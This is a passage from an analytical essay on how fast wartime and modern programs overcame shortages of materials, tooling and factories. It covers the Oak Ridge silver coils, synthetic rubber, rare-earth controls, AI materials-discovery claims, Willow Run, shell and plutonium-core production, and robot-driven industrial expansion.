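A factory can't build a finished design without the right material. A program may have to wait because nobody has found a suitable material, because one exists only in laboratory amounts, or because a plant already makes it but engineers lack the test records to trust it in service. For the atomic bomb, most of the wait was for enough material. Two other shortages in the same war show how much a substitute can shorten that kind of wait.

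### Treasury silver at Oak Ridge

The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, code-named Y-12, needed enormous magnets, whose coils would normally have been made of copper. In the summer of 1942, American war industry needed far more copper than the country could supply, so the Army turned to the Treasury for silver. According to Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025), a blog post made up mostly of extracts from Groves's memoirs, the Treasury could spare some 47,000 tons immediately and 39,000 more if Congress agreed, and the Army would return whatever it borrowed six months after the war.

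The Army first asked for between 5,000 and 10,000 tons of silver but took 14,700 (Y-12, *Our Hidden Past*). The silver went into all of the roughly 800 coils for the plant's first stage and about 150 coils for the second (Y-12, *Electromagnetic separation of isotopes at Oak Ridge*, 2011). Contractors began melting the bars in October 1942 (Reed, *Bullion to B-fields*), four months before builders broke ground for the plant (Atomic Archive).

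Silver could replace copper in the magnet coils because they needed only electrical conductivity, and silver conducts slightly better than copper. The government already owned the silver in refined form, and Phelps Dodge, a copper company, could shape it on its existing machines. All but 67 tons went back to the Treasury after the war, and the rest followed by 1970. Inside Science's *Silver Crucial For WWII Bomb* (2010) puts the final loss at about 0.04 percent. The first magnets failed in late 1943 because of tight windings and dirt in the cooling oil, not because of the silver.

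Silver is denser than copper, so the silver coils weighed about a tenth more than copper ones of the same resistance. The loan replaced about 13,000 tons of copper, a little over 1 percent of what American mines produced in a year. A project with top priority could probably have seized that much copper, leaving less for cable and shell cases. If so, using silver saved the Army a fight over allocations and perhaps a few months. No record shows how long the plant would have waited for copper.

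The Treasury lent silver to other borrowers besides the Army. It planned to lend more than 40,000 tons to war plants, including at least 14,000 to the aluminum company Alcoa, according to Time's *Mining Silver in Uniform*. Alcoa and Oak Ridge together would have used about three fifths of the silver that the Treasury could lend without a new law. That left enough for a third borrower of that size on the same terms, but a fourth would have had to wait for Congress to pass one.

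An AI system could have suggested silver as a substitute for copper in the Manhattan Project's magnet coils in seconds, but this would have saved little time, because engineers thought of it within weeks of their first calculations. The idea was useful because the Treasury had a large stock of silver and was willing to lend it.

### Synthetic rubber, 1942–45

The rubber shortage was much larger. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all US imports of natural rubber, according to the economist Field, and the United States had practically no source of its own. The government responded with a crash program to make GR-S, a synthetic rubber suitable for tires. The output figures come from PSLC, a teaching website about polymers.

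| Year | GR-S output (long tons) | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 49 |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 3.7 |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 1.1 |

ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) gives the same figure for 1945 but 3,271 tons by mid-1942. The difference is probably due to two swapped digits and is negligible next to the later years' figures.

GR-S was Buna S, a synthetic rubber that the German chemical company I.G. Farben had developed. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for the US Senate, covers its history. Germany made synthetic rubber part of a drive for self-sufficiency in 1934, and by 1938 it had made much progress toward using Buna S in tires. Standard Oil of New Jersey shared patents with I.G. Farben, and German experts brought test data and finished tires to American manufacturers in 1938 and 1939. In September 1939 the two companies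 split their rights, and Standard got the US rights.

The American program therefore started in 1942 with a rubber that already worked. If the Americans had first had to repeat Germany's four years of development, and had then built plants at the same pace, they would have reached their 1944 output in about 1948. The history of butyl, another synthetic rubber, supports this rough estimate. Two Standard chemists discovered it in 1937, but it made up only a small part of wartime output. Its main ingredient was also needed for aviation fuel, so making more butyl meant making less fuel.

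Using known chemistry saved years, but the plants still had to be built. Construction of the first unit for making butadiene, the main ingredient of GR-S, began at Institute, West Virginia, in April 1942. The unit was producing by January 1943, which is very fast for a chemical plant. But when the whole complex formally opened, only 30 percent of the national program was complete, according to Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*.

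A stockpile covered the gap. Time reports that essential needs for the year were 609,000 long tons, while the country had 443,000 tons of natural rubber in stock and expected to import 54,000. Without synthetic rubber, the stock and imports together would have lasted about ten months.

The Rubber Survey Committee, which reviewed the rubber program for the president in 1942, asked for more capacity and recommended no further substitutions in the existing plans. New processes kept appearing, some better than those under construction, but each switch would have meant new drawings and equipment orders. AI that proposed an improved process every week would have made that advice harder to follow.

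An earlier decision to build synthetic rubber plants would have helped more than faster chemistry. Standard's research director briefed the military's Munitions Board on Buna S, a synthetic rubber, on 12 January 1939. In August 1940 industry offered plans for plants that could make 100,000 tons a year. Large-scale construction began only after Pearl Harbor, about 16 months later, and Field blames the head of the government's lending agency, Jesse Jones, for much of the delay.

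Tires made from the substitute, GR-S, also ran hotter than natural rubber ones. Cars could tolerate the heat, but heavily loaded trucks and bombers could not, so manufacturers kept using some natural rubber in the largest tires. Tire factories needed rubber that behaved the same in every delivery, so all the plants had to meet the same specifications. NIST, the US standards institute, helped standardize the tests from 1943.

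### Rare earths and rocket propellant

The closest present equivalent to the rubber shortage involves rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in strong, compact magnets for missiles, aircraft and electric motors. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring a license for each export of seven of these metals. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot.

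That October China extended its controls to five more elements and to foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, but it suspended the new measures after a summit between Trump and Xi. On 9 November 2026 it prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April 2025 licenses remain in force.

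China has also suspended, until 27 January 2027, its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and defense systems. The suspension does not help weapons makers much. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research institute, notes that a separate ban on sales to American military users still applies, in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

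Opening a new mine is the slowest way for a country to replace a lost supplier. The International Energy Agency, in *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2021), found that mines opened in the 2010s had taken an average of 16.5 years from discovery to first production. Only the last few of those years went to construction. A crash program could cut out permitting and the search for investors, and it would normally start from a deposit that geologists had already mapped. AI might find deposits faster, but a country in a hurry seldom lacks known ones.

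Refining is a more immediate obstacle than mining for rare earths, because the elements are chemically so similar that separating them takes many steps. The United States has a working rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass, California, but for years it sent its concentrate to China. The mine's owner, MP Materials, began restoring separation there around the end of 2020. In late 2023 it was producing separated magnet metals, though not yet the scarcer dysprosium and terbium. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become a large shareholder in the company and to guarantee a minimum price for ten years. The deal included a new magnet factory, which the company expected to start up in 2028.

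Most solid-fuel missiles depend on ammonium perchlorate, which supplies the oxygen for the fuel to burn. A single American company, American Pacific, has made nearly all of the domestic supply for decades. The number of large American missile-motor makers fell from six to two in the twenty years before 2017, according to a 2017 GAO report. New makers have since entered the business, including the defense company Anduril, which bought a small motor maker in 2023 and opened a full-scale factory in Mississippi in August 2025. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would invest $1 billion in the missile-motor business of L3Harris, one of the two older makers.

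An accident provides the best evidence of how fast a country can replace a propellant plant. In May 1988, explosions destroyed a factory in Henderson, Nevada, one of two American producers of ammonium perchlorate. The space shuttle and several missile programs depended on the chemical, so the government had a strong reason to replace the plant quickly. A replacement opened in Utah the following year.

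| New source of supply | Time | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | about 16 years | World average, from discovery |
| Rare-earth separation | about 3 years | Mountain Pass, at an existing mine |
| Magnet factory | about 3 years | MP Materials, planned |
| Rocket motor factory | about 2 years | Anduril, from purchase of a small maker |
| Propellant chemical plant | a little over 1 year | Utah, 1988–89, known process |

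All but the first of these projects used known processes and had a government willing to pay, so their times are close to crash pace. AI could shorten the time spent on engineering drawings and help operators get a new plant running smoothly, the stage where a separation plant may lose the most time. It could also reduce the amount of a scarce element each product needs. None of this would help a program that needed magnets within a year and had no stock.

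### Predicted compounds and real ones

In late 2023 two papers suggested that AI would soon make new materials much easier to find. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2023) described GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed new crystals, mostly by altering known ones, and used a neural network to estimate the energy of each. Quantum-mechanical calculations then checked the promising ones, and the network was trained further on the results. GNoME predicted 2.2 million new structures, of which about 380,000 counted as stable.

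A compound counts as stable here if no mixture of other known compounds has a lower energy for the same atoms in the same proportions. The calculation assumes a perfect crystal at absolute zero. It doesn't show how to make the compound, whether it will crack, or what it costs.

Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures, which shows that the method can identify real compounds. But *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) found little evidence that GNoME's list of predicted compounds included any that were new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 of them contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which no manufacturer could use.

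The second paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and colleagues, 2023), described the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley. Its task was to make 58 compounds that calculations had predicted. Software chose recipes from the published literature, and robots mixed and heated the powders. A model then interpreted X-ray measurements of the product and changed the recipe if the first attempt failed. The paper reported that the laboratory made 41 of the 58 compounds in 17 days.

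Leeman, Liu, Stiles and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which atoms of different elements share positions at random, whereas the predictions had assumed an ordered arrangement. The claim of automation is better supported than the claim of discovery, since the laboratory did run for 17 days with little human help, but it was weak at identifying what it had made.

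*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a widely quoted preprint by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, claimed that scientists at a large company discovered 44 percent more materials with AI. In May 2025 the university announced that it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

Later systems start from a desired property. Zeni, Pinsler, Zügner and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, asked Microsoft's MatterGen for a crystal with a particular stiffness. They made one candidate, and its stiffness was within 20 percent of the target. This is a better test than counting stable structures, but it covers only one crystal, and atoms in the sample again shared positions that were separate in the predicted structure.

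By 2026 investment had shifted toward combining prediction with automated laboratories. The startup Periodic Labs raised $300 million in 2025 to do this, and Google DeepMind announced an automated materials laboratory in Britain, due to open in 2026. Finding new strategic materials is also one of the aims of the Genesis Mission, according to War on the Rocks. None of these announcements included a material that engineers had qualified for a weapon. Aires Tide, the test vehicle that the weapons laboratories designed with AI, was 3D-printed in Inconel, an alloy that industry has used for decades.

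Weapons also need a different kind of material from most of those on GNoME's list. The strength of a steel or nickel alloy depends on grains, particles and defects that form during casting, forging and heating, so two bars with identical chemistry can differ greatly in strength. Predicting that strength is harder than predicting the energy of a perfect crystal. AI may do it well given enough records from mills, but companies own most of those records.

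### Years to qualify

In 2011 the White House's Materials Genome Initiative estimated that a new material usually takes 10 to 20 years to go from first research to first use. It aimed to halve that time with computing and shared data, so the goal predates current AI systems. The table splits the total into rough ranges, which vary widely between materials such as paints and turbine alloys.

| Step | Typical time | What AI could shorten |
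|---|---|---|
| Predicting a candidate | 1 to 3 years | Most of it |
| Making a first sample | a few months to 2 years | Some of it, with automated laboratories |
| Making it in quantity | 2 to 5 years | A little |
| Qualifying it for service | 3 to 10 years | Some of it, if officials accept fewer tests |

Suppose a material takes two years to predict, one to make as a sample, four to produce in quantity and eight to qualify, 15 in all. If AI cut prediction to a month and halved the time to make a sample, the total would be about 12.6 years, a speedup of 1.19. Halving only the qualification time would bring the total to 11 years, a speedup of 1.36.

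Qualifying a material is slow partly for statistical reasons. For critical aircraft parts, American designers use a strength value that at least 99 percent of the material should exceed, with 95 percent confidence. If they test n specimens and use the lowest result, that value will be too high when all n specimens happen to be stronger than the true value, which has a probability of 0.99^n. This probability falls below 5 percent only when n reaches 299. If strengths follow a known statistical distribution, about 100 specimens are enough, but they must come from around ten separate production batches, so the plant must already be running.

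Some tests also last as long as the effect they measure. Hot metal under load stretches slowly, and a 10,000-hour test takes nearly 14 months. Running more machines produces more results, but none sooner. A good model can extrapolate from shorter tests, as engineers have long done with simple formulas, and it can identify which planned tests would add no useful information.

Ferrium S53, a steel for aircraft landing gear, is an example of what computing achieved before language models. The American company QuesTek designed it largely by calculation, starting around 2000. The steel first flew on an Air Force trainer in December 2010. Most of those ten years went to making, testing and certifying the steel rather than finding it.

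A wartime crash program could skip most long-duration materials tests, because a missile part may have to work for only a few minutes, while an airliner part must last for decades. But missiles can sit in storage for years before they fly, and a propellant or glue that has not been through aging tests may fail in a way nobody predicted. A government can take that risk if it expects to fire its missiles within months, but not if it is building a stockpile to deter a war.

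### Designing around a shortage

If a material is scarce, AI could look for a design that doesn't need it. The silver coils are the best evidence for this approach. They show that substitution is quick when the part depends on one well-understood property, a stock of the substitute already exists, and the same machines can work it. AI should be good at finding such substitutes, because the useful fact may be in another industry's catalog. It can also redesign the surrounding parts in days, so it could be worth using substitutes that an engineering team would once have rejected as too much work.

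Even a close substitute can cause problems in a system designed around the original material. When Y-12 later replaced some silver coils with copper ones, the copper needed much more current than the existing generators could supply, according to Y-12's *Ivory (soap) Flakes and historic artifacts*. The two metals differ in conductivity by only about 6 percent. The swap worked, but it required other equipment.

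Replacing a material is slow when the part needs several properties at once. A magnet in a missile fin must be strong, small and able to survive heat. An older type based on samarium and cobalt meets those needs, but samarium is one of the seven elements for which China has required export licenses since April 2025. Magnets with less dysprosium already save some of the supply. Some electric cars use motors without permanent magnets, but these are usually bulkier for the same force, and a missile fin has little room.

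Iron nitride is the obvious candidate for a magnet without rare earths, because iron and nitrogen are cheap and plentiful. Japanese researchers reported its unusually strong magnetism in 1972, and most of the time since then went to finding a way to make it in bulk. An American company, Niron Magnetics, began building its first full-scale factory only in 2025, and the material still loses its magnetism more easily than the best rare-earth magnets.

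Propellants are even harder to replace, because a new ingredient changes how fast the fuel burns and how it ages. The maker would have to retest the motor, and the missile's range and guidance settings might change. Even if AI proposed a substitute in an afternoon, a missile already in production could have to go back to the test range. For a war expected to last a year or two, building a second plant for the old ingredient would often be quicker.

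## Production tooling and factories

A program with a working prototype and enough material still has to prepare a factory. Skilled mechanics can build a prototype by hand, adjusting the parts until they fit, but ordinary workers have to build the production copies from parts that fit without adjustment.

Several tasks come before a factory's first acceptable output, meaning the first item that passes the customer's inspection. In process design, engineers divide the weapon into parts and decide which machine will make each one, in what order, and how inspectors will check it. The factory needs machine tools, the lathes, milling machines, grinders and presses that cut and shape metal. It also needs tooling, such as dies, the shaped blocks that a press uses to stamp out parts. Someone has to put up a building, find suppliers for the parts the factory won't make, and hire and train workers.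 The factory then does trial runs until an item passes inspection.

Most of these tasks can overlap, and construction is often not the slowest. In August 1940 the US War Department let aircraft makers buy tooling and materials before they had signed contracts for their new plants. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history The Army Air Forces in World War II, reports that those purchases cost more than the construction.

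### The machine-tool shortage of 1940–42

The American machine-tool industry was small in 1940. When aircraft makers began placing large orders that February, one of the biggest toolmakers had a backlog of only $9 million, the largest in its history, according to Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*. Most toolmakers preferred rationing their customers to expanding. Mason Britton, a publisher who worked out the priority system for machine tools, found that government officials wanted new plants but were slow to realize that the buildings would be useless without tools, according to his old magazine, *American Machinist*.

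The industry then grew very quickly. The 1939 figure in the table comes from Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools* and the others from Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, which appeared in 1942.

| Year | Machine-tool output (million dollars) | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 200 | |
| 1940 | 450 | 2.3 |
| 1941 | 775 | 1.7 |
| 1942 (forecast) | 1,500 | 1.9 |

The earlier of the two articles gives $840 million for 1941. On either figure, output roughly doubled every year.

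Arms factories still had to wait for machine tools. In the spring of 1941 Curtiss-Wright, Ford, Allison and Continental were all behind on aircraft engines because they lacked them, according to *The Production Record*, another chapter of The Army Air Forces in World War II. The Martin company's bomber plant at Omaha was supposed to be fully equipped by 1 January 1942 but had only half its tools by then. Even the smallest subcontractors were short of tools, and their late parts delayed the completion of aircraft elsewhere.

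The official historians concluded that nobody could measure how much delay the machine tool shortage caused, because manufacturers had a reason to blame their toolmakers and many had other problems too. But for most weapons in use in 1942, more than a year had passed between the order for the tools and the weapon reaching soldiers. Time magazine pointed out that year that most of these weapons were about six months old, that the plants that made them had started up in 1941, and that the machine tools had been ordered earlier still.

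Ordering early was the best remedy. Britain and France bought American aircraft heavily in 1939 and 1940 and paid for much of the first expansion of the plants. The official history estimates that this brought the peak of American aircraft production forward by as much as a year. In 1940 the aircraft industry bought more machine tools than the car industry for the first time, so it was ahead in the queue when other buyers began ordering.

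AI might have helped allocate machine tools. After Pearl Harbor the government set up a pool of common machine tools and assigned them to the factories that needed them, which proved very helpful. Software tracking the location and workload of every lathe in the country could have done this better, and in 1940 instead of 1942. But it could not have supplied the missing lathes, and the aircraft industry had most of its tools by the end of 1942 anyway. Complaints then shifted to aluminum, especially forgings and other special shapes, and in late 1943 to a feared shortage of workers.

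### Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan is the best-known attempt to make aircraft the way Detroit made cars. Early in the planning, Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, visited the San Diego factory of Consolidated, which had designed the B-24 heavy bomber. Workers there were assembling planes outdoors, where the hot sun distorted the parts, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history by The Henry Ford museum. Sorensen could not guarantee that Ford's precise parts would fit planes built that way. The government first planned for Willow Run to make 100 sets of B-24 parts a month for other companies to assemble. In 1941 it tripled the plant's planned size and raised the monthly target to 150 sets of parts and 200 complete bombers.

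The months in this table run from groundbreaking.

| Date | Event | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 0 |
| 15 May 1942 | First bomber flies, by one account | 13 |
| September 1942 | First bomber flies, by another account | 17 |
| March 1944 | One bomber every 63 minutes | 35 |

The May date comes from Business Insider, and the September date comes from *Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an enthusiast's article on Mac's Motor City Garage. The earliest plane relied heavily on Consolidated's parts, so the dates probably differ because the sources use different definitions of a Ford bomber. The hourly rate is from The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*. By the time Ford reached that rate, total American munitions output was at its peak, which *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* places in late 1943 and early 1944.

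The building went up quickly, but the tooling took much longer. According to the Ann Arbor District Library, 900 people worked day and night, seven days a week, to design the tooling. The bomber's 1,225,000 parts needed more than 30,000 dies, as many as eight or nine car model changes would require. Ford used hard steel dies, which last through long production runs, while aircraft makers used softer ones that they could make and alter quickly. The hard dies became a handicap because the design kept changing. The Army issued eight sets of changes between September 1940 and December 1941, and later ones delayed and sometimes stopped production, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*.

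Ford reached production later than most other airframe makers and needed more of their help than it had expected. But new plants run by other companies were slow too. No combat-plane plant that the government authorized after June 1940 had produced an aircraft by Pearl Harbor, and none reached full production before 1943. The new bomber plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha got their construction contracts in February and March 1941. In December 1942 they were running at 20 percent of capacity or less, and the Army Air Forces expected full operation only in late 1943, about 32 months after the contracts. Aircraft production in the first year of the war depended on existing factories that had been enlarged.

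AI would have helped Willow Run most with production paperwork. The Washtenaw Voice reports that engineers turned out five miles of blueprints a day for four months. A hypothetical estimate could assume that all four months were on the critical path and AI removed them, and that better planning halved the 22 months between the first flight in May 1942 and steady output of one bomber an hour. The plant would then have reached that rate 20 months after groundbreaking instead of 35, a speedup of 1.75. Both assumptions are generous, since the drawing overlapped with construction and many of the 22 months went to making dies and finding workers.

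One piece of wartime evidence suggests that AI could speed up production a great deal. According to a study that the official historians quote, the time aircraft companies needed to build up their management was a principal limit on how fast they could expand. Average employment at the five leading airframe companies rose from 3,500 at the end of 1938 to over 100,000 at the end of 1943. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, who chaired the Aircraft Production Board, blamed a lag in production mainly on poor management, while the Army Air Forces blamed shortages of materials. If Wilson was right, software that could plan, schedule and train would have addressed the main cause of delay. The historians did not settle the dispute, and each side had a reason to protect someone from blame.

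### Plutonium cores and artillery shells

The closest modern comparisons are two products whose designs need almost no work. The first American warheads to get new plutonium cores will use a core type from the 1980s. The basic design of the 155 mm shell, NATO's standard heavy artillery round, is much older.

The United States made cores in quantity at Rocky Flats, Colorado, until 1989. Los Alamos made about 30 between 2007 and 2011 and then stopped. In 2014 Congress ordered production to restart, with at least 10 cores in 2024 and a rate of 80 a year in 2027. It later moved the date for reaching 80 a year to 2030. The need for artillery shells became urgent after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when American plants were making about 14,000 a month.

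| Product | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium cores | At least 10 in 2024 | First core accepted for the stockpile in October 2024 |
| Plutonium cores | 80 a year by 2027, then by 2030 | In 2021 the agency in charge said the second plant would take until 2032–35 |
| 155 mm shells | 40,000 a month by 2025 | Met in the fall of 2024 |
| 155 mm shells | 100,000 a month by late 2025 | About 40,000 in mid-2025, with the target moved to 2026 |

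The first core was finished ten years after the law that ordered it. Los Alamos had to clear space in a 1970s plutonium building that other programs were using, install equipment, train new staff and get them security clearances. For the second plant, the government chose an unfinished factory in South Carolina designed to make reactor fuel. Designing a warhead faster would not have shortened any of this work.

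However, the cores are poor evidence of how fast a crash program could move. The government broke ground at Rocky Flats in 1951 and was operating the plant in 1952. It moved that fast partly by accepting risks it would not accept now, and the plant later had serious plutonium fires and contaminated the land around it. Much of today's delay therefore comes from safety rules, which a frightened government could relax.

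Shell production had money and political attention. The Army met its lower target mostly by adding machines and shifts at plants that were already working. The higher target depended on new plants, including an automated factory that General Dynamics opened in Mesquite, Texas, in May 2024. It was meant to produce 30,000 shell bodies a month and was still far short of that a year later. The extra shells also needed explosive and propellant, and the last American TNT plant had closed in 1986. The Army ordered a replacement in November 2024, due to be finished in 2028. As in 1942, the new factories ran late, while existing ones delivered more or less on time.

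AI could shorten the trial runs of a new shell production line by identifying which machine setting causes a bad batch. That may save months at a plant such as the one in Mesquite, Texas. It does less to recover the time lost when a government places its orders two years too late.

### Weapons that avoid the bottleneck

The weapons that were produced fastest needed little new tooling. For the GBU-28 bunker bomb of 1991, the Air Force used surplus barrels from Army howitzers as bomb bodies. The barrels were already made of suitably heavy, strong steel, an Army arsenal had machines that could work them, and the guidance kit was adapted from an existing one. The 13 days from go-ahead to first use included almost none of the work described in this section, because others had done it years earlier to make the howitzers.

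Making a thousand of the bombs would have been harder, because old barrels were in limited supply. The Air Force needed only a few, so the shortage hardly mattered. Later bombs had bodies forged for the purpose.

AI could have helped here because the idea came late. If software had matched the surplus barrels to the need in October 1990, when the Air Force began comparing options, and commanders had acted on it, the same 28 days of work would have delivered the bomb in November, two months before the air war began. But commanders would have had to worry about deep bunkers before they had tried to hit any.

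Britain's Sten submachine gun shows how to avoid the bottleneck in mass production. After the evacuation from Dunkirk in 1940, the army needed cheap automatic weapons faster than the arms factories could make them. At the end of that year, two designers at the government's Enfield works drew a gun made mostly of simple pressed and welded parts. Testers had a prototype in January 1941, and troops had the gun by the end of the year. Ordinary metalworking firms made the parts, and Lines Brothers, a toy company, built hundreds of thousands of complete guns. Total production was about four million.

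Simplifying the Sten lowered its quality. The guns jammed and sometimes went off when dropped, and soldiers disliked them. The designers accepted this because the alternative was no gun. AI is well suited to designing for the machines at hand, since a program could redraw a part for each of a hundred workshops. This approach works best for simple weapons. Ford's engineers also simplified the B-24, for example by reducing a landing-gear pivot to three large castings, but the bomber still needed its 30,000 dies.

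The B61-13 nuclear bomb was built on a production line that was already running. The Pentagon announced it in October 2023, and the first one was finished 19 months later, in May 2025, almost a year early. The closely related B61-12 had taken almost ten years from the start of full engineering work to its first unit in November 2021, including a long delay over faulty electrical parts. The B61-13 uses the B61-12's tail kit and electronics and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, nuclear parts from an older version, so it needed no new plutonium cores. The Pentagon also planned to build few B61-13s, in place of some B61-12s.

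| Weapon | What already existed | Time | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBU-28 | Gun barrels, guidance kit, machine shop | 28 days for development and deployment | Supply of old barrels |
| Sten | Metal presses and welders across the country | Under a year to issue | Only suits simple weapons |
| B61-13 | Production line, tail kit, nuclear parts | 19 months to first unit | Few bombs, close to an existing one |

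A country could get a new weapon every few months this way, as long as each one was similar to something it was already making. Such weapons are usually variants, but a new generation of weapons is less likely to fit the existing machinery.

### How far printing extends this

Additive manufacturing is a more general way to avoid tooling, since a printer needs no dies. CoAspire, a small American missile company, had its partner Divergent print the structure of a cruise missile called RAACM, roughly the size of a 500-pound bomb. Divergent refined the design with its software, printed the parts, assembled them with robots and delivered the first hardware in week 10, according to the companies' announcement in Defense and Munitions, a trade magazine. The plan was for complete test missiles to enter ground testing by week 14. The missile later flew, but the announcement gives neither a flight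 date nor a production rate.

Ten weeks is very fast compared with the year or more that dies can take. But Divergent made only the fuselages, wings and fins. The missile also has a jet engine, a guidance system and a warhead, and CoAspire's suppliers are spread across 26 states and two European countries. If engines take nine months to arrive, making a fuselage in ten weeks does not shorten the overall schedule once engineers have enough airframes for their tests.

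Printing each copy is also slow. The Aires Tide fuselage took roughly six days, so a printer working without a break would make about 61 a year, and 17 printers would need almost a year to make a thousand. If a conventional factory needed 12 months to get its dies and then made a thousand fuselages a month, it would deliver its thousandth at the end of month 13, more than a month after the printers, and would then pull far ahead. Printing therefore helps most with the first few hundred copies, and some missiles may never be made in larger numbers. If the manufacturer already had more printers, printing would stay ahead for longer.

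The larger benefit of printing may come when the design changes. During the war, retooling for a new model could cost a single plant $18 million or more. To avoid stopping the lines, the Army Air Forces let factories build standard aircraft and sent them to separate modification centers for new guns, armor and radios. It opened 28 of these centers, which employed more than 45,000 workers at the peak. A printer can start on a revised fuselage as soon as the file is ready, so frequent AI-designed improvements would disrupt production of a printed missile much less than design changes disrupted production of the B-24. But revised engine mounts would still have to fit the engine that the supplier is shipping.

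### If AI built the factories too

All of this assumes that AI does only desk work while people and machines go on working as before. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reject that assumption in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from the institute Forethought. They argue that AI could eventually expand the whole physical economy very quickly, in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching each job through a phone camera and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In their estimate, output would double as average workers came closer to the best ones, triple as firms became better run, and double again as office workers moved to manual jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. The third stage uses nanotechnology,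 very small machines that copy themselves in days or weeks.

They estimate that in the second stage, robots and factories could double in number about once a year, even with today's physical technology. One calculation divides the annual output of American factories by the value of their equipment and buildings. The result is about a half, which suggests a doubling in two years, and running day and night under better management would cut that to a year or less. The other calculation starts from a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it could pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories lengthens that to around a year.

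This needs robots that can do any physical job as well as a good human worker, and AI that matches top human experts at planning and is cheap enough to use everywhere. Nearly all the output also has to go into further growth, not into weapons or consumer goods. If a country reinvested only a fifth of it in new capacity, the doubling would take about five years.

A one-year doubling is plausible by historical standards. The American machine-tool industry doubled in each of the three years from 1939, without computers or robots. Because it started small, it could draw people and materials from a much larger economy, and it more than doubled its workforce to 110,000 by the end of 1941. A young robot industry would have the same advantage until it grew large enough to compete with the rest of the economy for steel, power and magnets.

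The tenfold gain from the first stage looks too optimistic for a crash program. Wartime aircraft makers had new machines, pressure to produce and many extra workers, yet the airframe weight produced per employee per day rose 2.6 times between July 1941 and July 1944. AI might improve on that, but its advice can't shorten the months a machine shop needs to cut a die. Davidson and Hadshar themselves expect the physical speedup to start later and proceed more slowly than progress in AI software.

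AI 2027, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a much faster build-up. They compare it to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks, but expect it to go faster because superintelligent AI would manage it. In one ending, an AI company starts buying car plants in February 2028. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of the plants might yield 100,000 robots a month, and total production of new robots is on course to reach a million a month by the middle of the year. In the other ending, the robot factories reach a million a month by the end of 2028.

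Car companies in the 1940s converted their production more slowly than AI 2027 imagines. Willow Run needed 35 months to reach its full rate. Chrysler was much faster with tanks. It began building a plant near Detroit in September 1940 and finished its first few tanks seven months later, in April 1941. In the AI 2027 scenario, industry takes about five months to approach a million robots a month. AI 2027 concedes in a footnote that no past conversion was as fast, but argues that the AI systems could talk every worker through each step by phone while tracking every supplier's deliveries. It also cites a report that Elon Musk built a huge data center in about a tenth of the usual time, though it is very skeptical of that figure.

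Their reply deals well with the shortage of managers, where the wartime record most favors them, but less well with the supply of parts. A data center is largely a building full of finished computers that other factories have already made. A robot needs precise gears, motors and sensors that car plants don't make in such numbers, and the suppliers of those parts would have to order more machine tools. The scenario partly covers this by assuming that companies such as Tesla already have large robot factories in 2027. With enough of those, the build-up would mean expanding existing lines, which has always been the quick way, but reaching a million robots a month would still be a very large expansion.

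Kokotajlo's team notes that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and suggests that a robot economy might copy itself as fast. Weight is a poor guide to how fast that could happen, since a ton of grinding machine takes far more precise work to make than a ton of car body.

Even if factories did double every year, the benefit to a weapons program would depend on how long it had. Suppose a country's factories can either make one batch of weapons in a year or double themselves. Over two years, the country gets two batches whether it makes weapons throughout or doubles its factories first. Over three years the best plan gives four batches instead of three, and over five years it gives 16 instead of five. If factories doubled every month, they would multiply about 4,000 times in a year, so building factories first would help even a one-year program. Davidson and Hadshar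 associate speeds like that only with the third stage, which relies on machines that nobody has built yet.

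## Testing and proof

Testing finds design faults before production, since a factory turns out a faulty design as quickly as a sound one. Tests also measure how often a weapon works and persuade the people who will have to rely on it. One shot can expose a serious fault, but measuring reliability can take dozens or hundreds of shots. Persuading users depends less on the number of shots than on how closely the test resembles what they will face.

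### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose a weapon works with probability R each time, independently of the other times. The chance that it works n times in a row is R^n. A tester who wants to claim a reliability of at least R with 90 percent confidence needs a long enough run of successes that a weapon no better than R would manage it at most 10 percent of the time:

R^n ≤ 0.1, so n ≥ ln 0.1 / ln R

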